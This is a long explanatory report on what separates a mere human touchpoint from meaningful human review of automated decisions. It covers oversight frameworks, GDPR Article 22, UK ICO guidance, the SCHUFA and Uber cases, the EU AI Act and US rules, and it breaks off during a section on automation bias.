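# Human Touchpoints, Meaningful Human Review and the Expert in the Loop

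## What separates a human touchpoint from meaningful human review?

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people watch, check or correct a computer system that makes decisions about other people or acts on its own. Companies and public bodies use such systems to price insurance, rank job applicants and sort hospital patients by urgency. When someone asks what happens if the system gets a case wrong, the usual answer is that there is a "human in the loop". That phrase describes both a recruiter who reads the whole file and often disagrees with the software and an employee who clicks "approve" a few hundred times a day and has never chosen another option.

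A human touchpoint is any step in an automated process where a person is present, whether or not that person can affect the outcome. Many touchpoints involve no review. Meaningful human review is a touchpoint where the reviewer has the understanding, information, time, authority and independence to change the outcome before it takes effect.

### One decision from start to finish

When someone applies for a job, they provide data by typing answers into a web form and uploading a CV. A recruitment tool analyses the answers and scores how well the candidate fits the role, using weights that the recruiter chose for qualities such as adaptability. The score has no effect by itself, so the employer also sets thresholds. The hiring manager's dashboard might show scores of 70 or more out of 100 as green, scores under 40 as red, and the rest as amber. The manager looks at the colours and clicks to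 progress or reject the candidate, who then receives an email.

The same sequence also occurs outside recruitment, sometimes without the human step. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an insurer whose system reads drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe", converts the class into a risk score and bases the premium on it. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats the premium as automated decision-making (ADM) if no person plays a meaningful part in setting it. Lawyers call a decision with no meaningful human involvement "solely automated".

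A person can be involved at several points along this line, and each point limits what they can do. The designer comes first. Someone who raises the red threshold from 40 to 50 may decide more applications in a minute than the hiring manager does in a month, but without looking at any candidate. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) does not count design as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person and cannot alter a particular outcome. The guidance does not count data entry either.

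Later in the process, someone may approve or reject each case, as the hiring manager does, while others monitor the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide monitoring into layers by what the monitor can change. Among these monitors, only a real-time overseer can halt or correct a single output before it does harm, like a radiologist who fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. A systemic overseer watches many cases together and may, for instance, notice that the system's accuracy is drifting and have it retrained. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

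The last human touchpoint is the person who hears an appeal. The ICO describes a bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. Nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. The appeal may be thorough and may correct the result, but it comes after the decision has taken effect and reaches only customers who complain, so the ICO classes the original decision as lacking meaningful human involvement.

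### Gates and switches

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" roughly distinguish these positions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them in causal terms. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process produces no decision without the human's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

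An older scale of automation levels shows why they think the difference is one of kind. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but if the human falls asleep, the level 5 system does nothing while the level 6 system acts once the time runs out.

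Baum and Laux argue that a gate, which lets nothing past without a human act, is not necessarily the safer arrangement. Without the click there would be no decision, but the person might have clicked even if the decision had been wrong. An employee who approves everything is causally necessary to every output, yet a device that pressed the button automatically would produce exactly the same decisions. Approving outputs without weighing whether they are right is called rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor consciously and to intervene where needed, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. The employee who approves everything doesn't meet that definition, despite being in the loop. An operator on the loop who watches a dashboard and never intervenes may still be overseeing well, provided the operator would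 have acted on a bad output.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always corrective. They argue that a person whom the process needs in order to run is a component of it, and can oversee it only by also taking on a second role outside it. One person can hold both roles, but they warn that this creates conflicts of interest and reduces critical distance. This distinction seems a little too neat. A recruiter who must decide every application, and who reads each one with care, is reviewing the tool's output in any ordinary sense, and it adds little to say that the recruiter does so in a second role. Their argument is useful for telling touchpoints from reviews because it implies that we can't infer the quality of a person's attention from their causal position in the process.

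Baum and Laux look at whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Someone who reads the logs once a week and adjusts the system's settings can improve future decisions, but can't change those that have already taken effect. If the organisation holds decisions back until the weekly check, the same person can still change each one. Medical usage is looser. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses "human-on-the-loop" for tools that act first, with staff reviewing selected actions shortly afterwards. Such checks may be worth having, but they come too late to count as meaningful human review for the patient concerned.

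### The red, amber and green candidates

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on how employers use recruitment tools, shows both a human touchpoint and meaningful review on the same screen. A hiring manager can see each candidate's overall score, in red, amber or green, alongside the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks first at the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that they are solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked on each one.

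The manager, the software, the training and the formal power to disagree are the same for every candidate, and only the attention varies. Whether this employer's process includes meaningful human review therefore depends on the candidate. Green candidates get it, red candidates don't, and whether an amber candidate does depends on luck. Each decision about a person therefore has to be classified separately. In its draft guidance, the ICO likewise asks reviewers to apply its criteria every time they decide about someone, and it rejects ad hoc spot-checks because they would leave some decisions unchecked.

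The manager's habit also steers attention away from the mistakes that are hardest to find. If the tool scores a weak candidate green, the manager reads the answers, and the mistake has a fair chance of coming out then or at interview. If it scores a strong candidate red, the manager rejects them after one glance, and nobody at the company ever learns of the mistake. An auditor who counted overrides (cases where the reviewer changes or rejects the system's output) might find plenty among the greens and conclude that the review was working.

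By contrast, the ICO describes meaningful involvement as a recruiter going through all the scores, profiles and answers, with the CVs also to hand, and then deciding on each candidate. An employer might fairly object that this defeats much of the purpose of buying the tool. The ICO more or less concedes this, observing that such tools exist to reduce human labour. It allows an employer to let the software decide, but the employer must then treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards that go with them.

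### Five reviewers, each lacking one thing

Suppose a strong applicant scores red because she described her experience in words that the tool handles badly. Five managers each receive her application, and each lacks exactly one of the five conditions needed to review it properly.

One manager knows the job well, has the full file and enough time, and may reject the score without consequences, but doesn't understand how the tool works or where it tends to fail. The manager assumes a red score reflects a real weakness in the applicant, looks for one, and finds it, as one can in most applications. Expertise in the subject doesn't prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* requires clinicians to understand a system's intended use and failure modes as well as their medicine, and notes that an endoscopist may be unable to detect without help that the data have shifted from what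 the system was trained on. A reviewer who redoes the whole task may manage without this knowledge, but hardly anyone using these tools does that, and someone who checks selectively has to know where errors are likely.

Another reviewer understands the tool but lacks information, because the screen shows only a colour and a two-line summary. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a similar set-up, in which an AI system reads a student's message, assigns a category and a priority, and drafts a reply. A member of staff then sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer. If the summary omits the important sentence, they cannot recover it by reading the summary more carefully. Even access to all the tool's inputs may not be enough. Data Protection Report (2019), describing the ICO's earlier thinking, gives the example of a system that counts years of experience while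 the human assesses skills that the application form cannot capture. A reviewer who has only the information the system had tends to fall back on the system's answer.

The manager who lacks time has five hours to clear 300 applications, or one minute each. Spending ten minutes on this applicant's answers would expose the mistake, but the manager sensibly saves that time for people the company is likely to hire. Kent's example involves the same pressure, since dozens of cases are waiting and approval is the quickest way through the queue. Hurry also increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

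Lack of authority produces a different failure. Here the manager reads the file and sees that the score is wrong, but can only leave a comment that the regional office may not read. The applicant is still rejected. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study that uses the discharge of newborn babies from hospital as its test case, found that staff who recognised, documented or escalated a concern did not necessarily gain any control over the final decision. Such a review can be worse than none, because the manager's name is now on the rejection. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

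The last manager has the power to overrule the tool but lacks independence. Perhaps the director who bought the software reads the override figures every month and asks about them. The manager sees the mistake but worries about the director's questions and lets it through. Much milder pressure can also sway a reviewer. Kent notes that if approval takes one click while rejection needs several steps or a written justification, the design already favours approval.

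Independence also has a mental side, which is harder to see from outside. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its models have changed how the clinician judges which patients are in danger. Even when overriding the system, the clinician relies partly on what they have absorbed from it about risk. Such a reviewer may miss the same errors the system makes, even when no one is pressuring them.

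To repair its review, an organisation has to know which of these managers it employs, because more training helps someone who cannot recognise a wrong score but not someone who recognises it and keeps quiet. The five look identical in the records, which in each case show a human decision that agrees with the tool.

### How the list compares with others

A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen proposes four conditions for oversight of medical AI. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* explains that clinicians must know the system, have time to weigh its output, be entitled to challenge it, and be able in practice to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, lists the conditions under their technical names. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for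 Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on philosophy to propose a different set of four. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The two sets correspond roughly as follows.

| Condition | van de Sande and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Epistemic capacity | Epistemic access |
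| Information | Epistemic capacity, in part | Epistemic access |
| Time | Cognitive space | No separate condition |
| Authority | Decisional authority; intervention effectiveness | Causal power |
| Independence | No separate condition | Self-control; fitting intentions |

The medical list is better on authority because it separates permission to disagree from the practical ability to change the outcome. A doctor may have every right to reject a recommendation but be unable to stop it because the software has already acted on it. Anyone who uses only the word "authority" has to remember that it includes a working way to stop the decision in time.

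The medical list covers independence less thoroughly. A doctor who knows the system, has time, is allowed to challenge the output and can stop it would meet all four conditions, even if every override led to an awkward meeting with management. Perhaps a clinician's duty to the patient is meant to outweigh that pressure. Sterz and colleagues do address motivation, since they consider an overseer ineffective if she is unwilling to make the effort, whatever her powers.

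Their point about willingness also applies to the red, amber and green case. That manager had the candidates' answers, the training and the power to decide, and may or may not have had enough time. The five conditions make a real review possible, but someone still has to carry it out, for the red candidates as well as the green. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues accept that the knowledge and power an overseer needs vary with the setting, so the same conduct can be adequate in one job and inadequate in another.

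### Why "human in the loop" blurs the difference

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace part of the confusion to the "in the loop" metaphor. In engineering, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, and a human in that loop has some control over what the machinery does. In everyday speech, colleagues who keep you "in the loop" give you information without expecting you to act on it. When a company says its decision system has a human in the loop, listeners can assume that the employee has control when the employee is only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, meaning language that shows a system in the best light and leaves out what the person in it does. They accept the phrase "human in the loop" for systems that use people's feedback to improve the model, but note that this sort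 of loop was never meant to provide oversight.

Their case rests on argument and other people's studies, and they call for surveys and fieldwork on what these workers do all day. But their central complaint holds even under Baum and Laux's causal definitions, which give "in the loop" an exact meaning as a position in the decision process. A job applicant who is told that a human was in the loop learns that someone had to click, but not whether that person could see her answers, had more than a minute, or would have got into trouble for disagreeing. The same gap is opening with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that users are urged in guidelines and interface messages to review and double-check the output, while the mechanisms for doing so effectively are "virtually absent".

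Wilson and colleagues suggest asking, whenever the phrase comes up, what effect the human is supposed to have on the decision and what evidence there is of that effect.

One response to the problem is to choose the human more carefully. TDWI (2025), writing on data management, calls for a "qualified expert in the loop" for decisions such as approving a high-value loan or triaging a patient. The general expert-in-the-loop proposal is that people with relevant expertise should provide the oversight. A stronger version calls for a team that combines knowledge of the subject, the AI system, the law and the situation of the people affected.

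## How do laws and regulators tell the two apart?

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal distinction back to a French law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. The EU extended the idea to other decisions in a 1995 directive. It has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since May 2018, and much of the European argument about human review is about the word "solely" in that article.

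### What "solely" means in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person solely by automated processing and the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on them, such as refusing them credit online. The organisation may do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

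Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a decision is only partly automated, so a company has an incentive to have an employee approve the system's decisions as a formality. The EU's national privacy regulators addressed this through their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since taken the Working Party's place. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For a decision to fall outside Article 22, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much human involvement there is and at what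 stage.

Of the five conditions for meaningful review, the guidelines cover understanding, information and authority but leave out time and independence. A manager who has one minute per file and whose director dislikes overrides could therefore look compliant on paper. The word "routinely" gives a regulator some grounds to object, because a manager with so little time will probably end up applying the score to nearly everyone. The UK regulator used the same word in its early guidance, as Data Protection Report noted in 2019.

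### When the score is already the decision

The Working Party's test concerns the person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the question to an earlier stage, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied the score and its customers decided how to use it.

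The Court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency, which could explain the score, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

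So an employee at the bank who signs each refusal does not necessarily make the process human. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and a bank whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence could argue that they do not rely on it strongly enough to count. The bank would need evidence of what its staff do with low scores, which the Working Party's test also requires. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells hiring scores to employers, if those employers reject nearly everyone with a low score.

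People who want to challenge such a decision first have to find out how the company made it. In February 2025 the Court held in another credit case that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer.

### Uber's symbolic review and Uber's missing review

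Two Dutch proceedings against the ride-hailing company Uber show the difference between a weak review and none. In the first, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud argued that an algorithm had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist risk team had examined each case, and that two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the decision.

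The ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which must produce evidence about its reviewers and cannot simply show that it employs some. It also suggests that a second signature adds little if neither signatory can show the competence to judge the case. In a companion case, the same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions about their work.

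The second proceeding ended in a far larger penalty, with the Dutch data protection authority fining Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, describes it as the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

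The Dutch regulator that fined Uber found that the company's decisions to deactivate drivers were fully automated. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review at all. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) refers to a lack of "adequate human review", which might suggest that a reviewer did the job badly, but it also quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The case therefore offers no guidance on how thorough a review has to be. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court had given a final judgment by 8 October 2026.

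Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. As of October 2026 the old article still applied. Rijo writes that the Commission "tried" to change the Working Party's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, and the EDPB still used the word "prohibition" in its summary of the Uber case. Even if the proposal passed, companies would still argue about what counts as a real reviewer, because it keeps the word "solely".

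### The British test

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means if they apply certain safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

Article 22A also puts the Working Party's idea into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, because a reviewer may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations about which cases qualify.

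The ICO has tried to fill that gap. In the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

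The organisation should also keep a record of how the person took part. In the guidance's example of a process that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

These criteria are more specific than the ICO's earlier wording. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* described a solely automated process as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome", and accepted a decision as human if someone weighed up and interpreted the result first. The new draft adds what the reviewer has to know, but lists only knowledge of the system. A recruiter who understood the scoring tool perfectly but knew little about the job would meet that criterion. The draft also sets no minimum time per case and doesn't mention pressure from managers, though a reviewer who fears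 the consequences of an override arguably lacks real discretion.

The criteria are not final. The ICO's consultation on them closed on 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) gave that summer as the expected date for the finished guidance. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027. It will have more force than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

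### Involvement before, intervention after

Article 22C requires an organisation that takes solely automated decisions in the UK to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this "human intervention" from the "human involvement" in Article 22A. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether it counts as solely automated, whereas intervention happens afterwards, when the affected person asks for it.

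The draft guidance sets almost the same requirements for the person in both roles. A reviewer who intervenes needs authority, training and access to all the data the system used, and must also consider any new evidence the affected person supplies. Spot checks by the organisation don't satisfy the duty, because the affected person must be able to trigger the review. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and up to two more months for complex cases.

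Under the draft, organisations should also monitor the results. If reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge, the system may be faulty. But a low number of changes would be weak evidence that the system works if few people knew they could challenge a decision, and they can only do so if the organisation tells them a machine made it.

### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO concluded that many were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions.

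The ICO based this on how managers handled large numbers of applications. Employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores, and the ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers. It illustrates this with the manager who only glances at red scores. Some employers didn't intervene in low-scoring cases at all.

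The evidence is limited because the employers took part voluntarily and the ICO was not conducting an audit or a formal investigation. *Key findings* describes the work as a snapshot that examined processes and did not follow what happened to candidates. It does not report how many employers failed the test, so "many" can't be turned into a rate for the economy. The work does show that employers can sincerely believe they have human review when the regulator thinks they don't.

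Some employers began with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK, and automatically rejected anyone who gave the wrong answer. The ICO doesn't regard this filter as a decision by the system, because it only applies a fixed rule that a human chose. A score for "resourcefulness" does count as a decision by the system, because it involves evaluating the person.

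The ICO lets employers choose between real human involvement for every candidate and automated decisions with safeguards, and staff time weighs heavily in that choice. One example in the ICO's study is a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 early-career posts. At ten minutes per application, review would take one person about 1,670 hours, or roughly 42 forty-hour weeks. If the company relies on the Article 22C safeguards instead, it has to review only the applications of candidates who ask.

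Letting the software decide openly is lawful and may well be more honest than having a person click to approve its decisions. But the safeguards depend on candidates knowing how the decision was made, and most of the privacy notices the ICO examined were too general to tell them. Many employers, though, already had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis for proper safeguards.

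These findings also cast doubt on official figures about how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment from the same month, cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large firms, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that true prevalence is low because people remain involved. The recruitment study suggests otherwise, since it found employers using that label for decisions that the ICO considered automated. In another survey cited in the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The 84% presumably includes employers whose managers only glance at red scores.

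Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law to go further. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty to tell people when an organisation uses AI in ways that significantly affect them.

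The Committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. This standard would cover the intensive-care clinician who has absorbed a warning system's idea of risk, a problem that the ICO's draft criteria hardly address. It would also be difficult to enforce, because a regulator can inspect a reviewer's powers and training much more easily than the source of their opinion. Crick, a chief scientific adviser at a UK government department writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available.

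The Committee's report has no legal force. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Oversight as a duty in itself

Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, an organisation can choose to have no human in the decision and accept the consequences. The EU's AI Act, however, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, even if a person already takes the final decision.

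The Act divides the work between the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must allow the overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
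- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A well-designed override button is therefore not enough if the employer gives it to someone who doesn't know when to press it. "Support" could plausibly include enough time, but the Act doesn't define it or set a share of errors that overseers must catch. Crick values Article 14 because it addresses what oversight consists of, while other policies consider only whether a human is present.

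Article 14(5) contains the EU AI Act's only rule about how many people must check an output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a watchlist. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the user acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the settings where a false match could do most harm.

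The two people don't have to work together. The Act's explanatory recitals suggest that it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications. Separate checks are useful because a second checker who already knows the first one's answer may simply repeat it. But both people judge whether the two faces belong to the same person. The article doesn't require one of them to understand faces and the other to understand the software.

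None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Omnibus on AI is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

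### Protecting the person who disagrees

The EU's Platform Work Directive does the most to protect a reviewer's independence. It covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Member states were given until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. Companies must evaluate how their automated systems' decisions affect workers at least every two years, and must involve the workers' representatives. Companies must also provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight.

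The people who do this work need competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. This addresses the problem of the manager who spots a mistake but lets it through for fear of the director's questions. Formal protection won't remove milder pressure, and someone who has just lost a promotion may struggle to prove why. Still, the GDPR guidelines and the ICO's draft criteria offer no comparable protection.

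The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so the automatic closures in the Dutch case would be unlawful under it even if the driver had consented. The worker can ask for a review, and the company must reply with reasons within two weeks. The directive doesn't say how carefully the human must review a case before closing an account. A company that hired people just to click "deactivate" would therefore face the same question as in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which is whether the human involvement was meaningful.

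### Two American approaches

California's privacy regulator includes its test for human involvement in the definition of the technology it regulates. Its rules apply when a business uses automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or lending. A business avoids that description only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

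If the reviewer fails any of these, the business has to notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. In some cases, it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The Californian test resembles the Working Party's, but it more explicitly requires the reviewer to do the analysis as well as have the right to disagree. Neither the state nor the Working Party sets a minimum time for review or protects the reviewer from retaliation.

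Health insurers may use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, but several US states specify the profession of the person who must review the decision. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a denial on those grounds, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

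These are the clearest legal demands for subject expertise, and they guard against an insurance clerk overruling a doctor because a program suggested it. A licensed doctor may still give a case little attention. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial in a large batch, though Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. Arizona's wording addresses that kind of practice more directly than California's because it regulates how the medical director reviews a case as well as who reviews it. Neither law requires the clinician to understand how the software works or where it tends to fail.

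### Does any law require a team?

The table lists what each rule requires. The GDPR entry includes the Working Party's guidelines, and the UK entry includes the ICO's draft criteria.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | Required competence | Required authority | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Competence to change the decision | Change the decision | Not specified |
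| UK: Article 22A | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Training to understand the system (draft) | Alter the decision (draft) | Not specified |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Use of a high-risk system | Competence and training, including knowledge of the system's limits | Disregard, override or stop the system | Not specified |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14(5) (same postponement) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Competence and training | Confirm the match before anyone acts on it | At least two, checking separately |
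| EU: Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring of, or decisions about, platform workers | Competence and training | Override the system | "Sufficient human resources" |
| California: privacy rules (from January 2027) | Significant decision without qualifying human involvement | Ability to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Not specified |
| California and Arizona: health insurance | Denial of care on medical necessity | Licensed clinician competent in the issue (California); medical director (Arizona) | Make the determination | One is enough |

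None of these laws requires a cross-functional team, one that combines different kinds of expertise. Under most of them, a single reviewer with the right training and powers would be enough. Article 14(5) requires a second person with the same kind of competence as the first. The Platform Work Directive comes closest because its evaluation every two years involves workers' representatives, who may know things about the job that the company's staff do not. These representatives help assess the system's effects over time, but they have no vote on whether a particular driver keeps an account.

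Laws and regulators also differ on which expertise a reviewer needs. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should understand the system, whereas the insurance laws require medical expertise. An organisation that wanted both would often have to choose between using two people and finding one with unusual training.

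## Why do reviewers approve outputs they should stop?

Most of the rules above regulate a reviewer's training and powers, but a reviewer can have both and still approve a wrong output. Sometimes the machine's answer distorts the reviewer's judgement, and sometimes the employer has arranged the work so that approving is the only sensible choice. The two often occur together, which makes it hard to say afterwards why a particular mistake got through.

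### Following the machine

Automation bias begins as a reasonable shortcut. After a few weeks with a system, a reviewer finds that it is usually right. Checking takes effort, so the reviewer starts to accept the output without checking and turns to the other evidence only when something seems odd. When the system then makes a mistake, nothing seems odd, because the reviewer was relying on the system to detect problems.

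In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared two groups in a simulated flight task. One group had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the other had only their instruments. The group without the aid did better. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate gauges contradicted it. A recruiter can make the same two mistakes, by overlooking a problem that the tool didn't flag or by rejecting a strong applicant because of a red score, even though the applicant's good answers are on the same screen.

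Even a reviewer who looks at the evidence can give the output too much weight. Alex Moehring, who studies how people work with AI, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. Suppose a recruiter doubts a candidate because of a two-year gap in the CV, and the tool then gives a low score. The score seems to the recruiter like a second opinion confirming the doubt. But it is based on the same CV and may reflect the same gap, in which case the recruiter has become more confident without learning anything. Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using.

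### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgement. A reviewer who sees the output before the file tends to ask whether there is any reason to depart from it, which is easier than asking what the right decision is. The reviewer reads ambiguous facts in the output's favour and stops at the first acceptable answer, which is usually close to the output.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, measured how much an on-screen recommendation influences people. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, on the first round of its 2024 competition for ideas to make healthcare fairer. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 submissions and asked 228 people to pass or reject them. This group included 72 MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, whom the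 researchers counted as experts, and 156 students or recent graduates.

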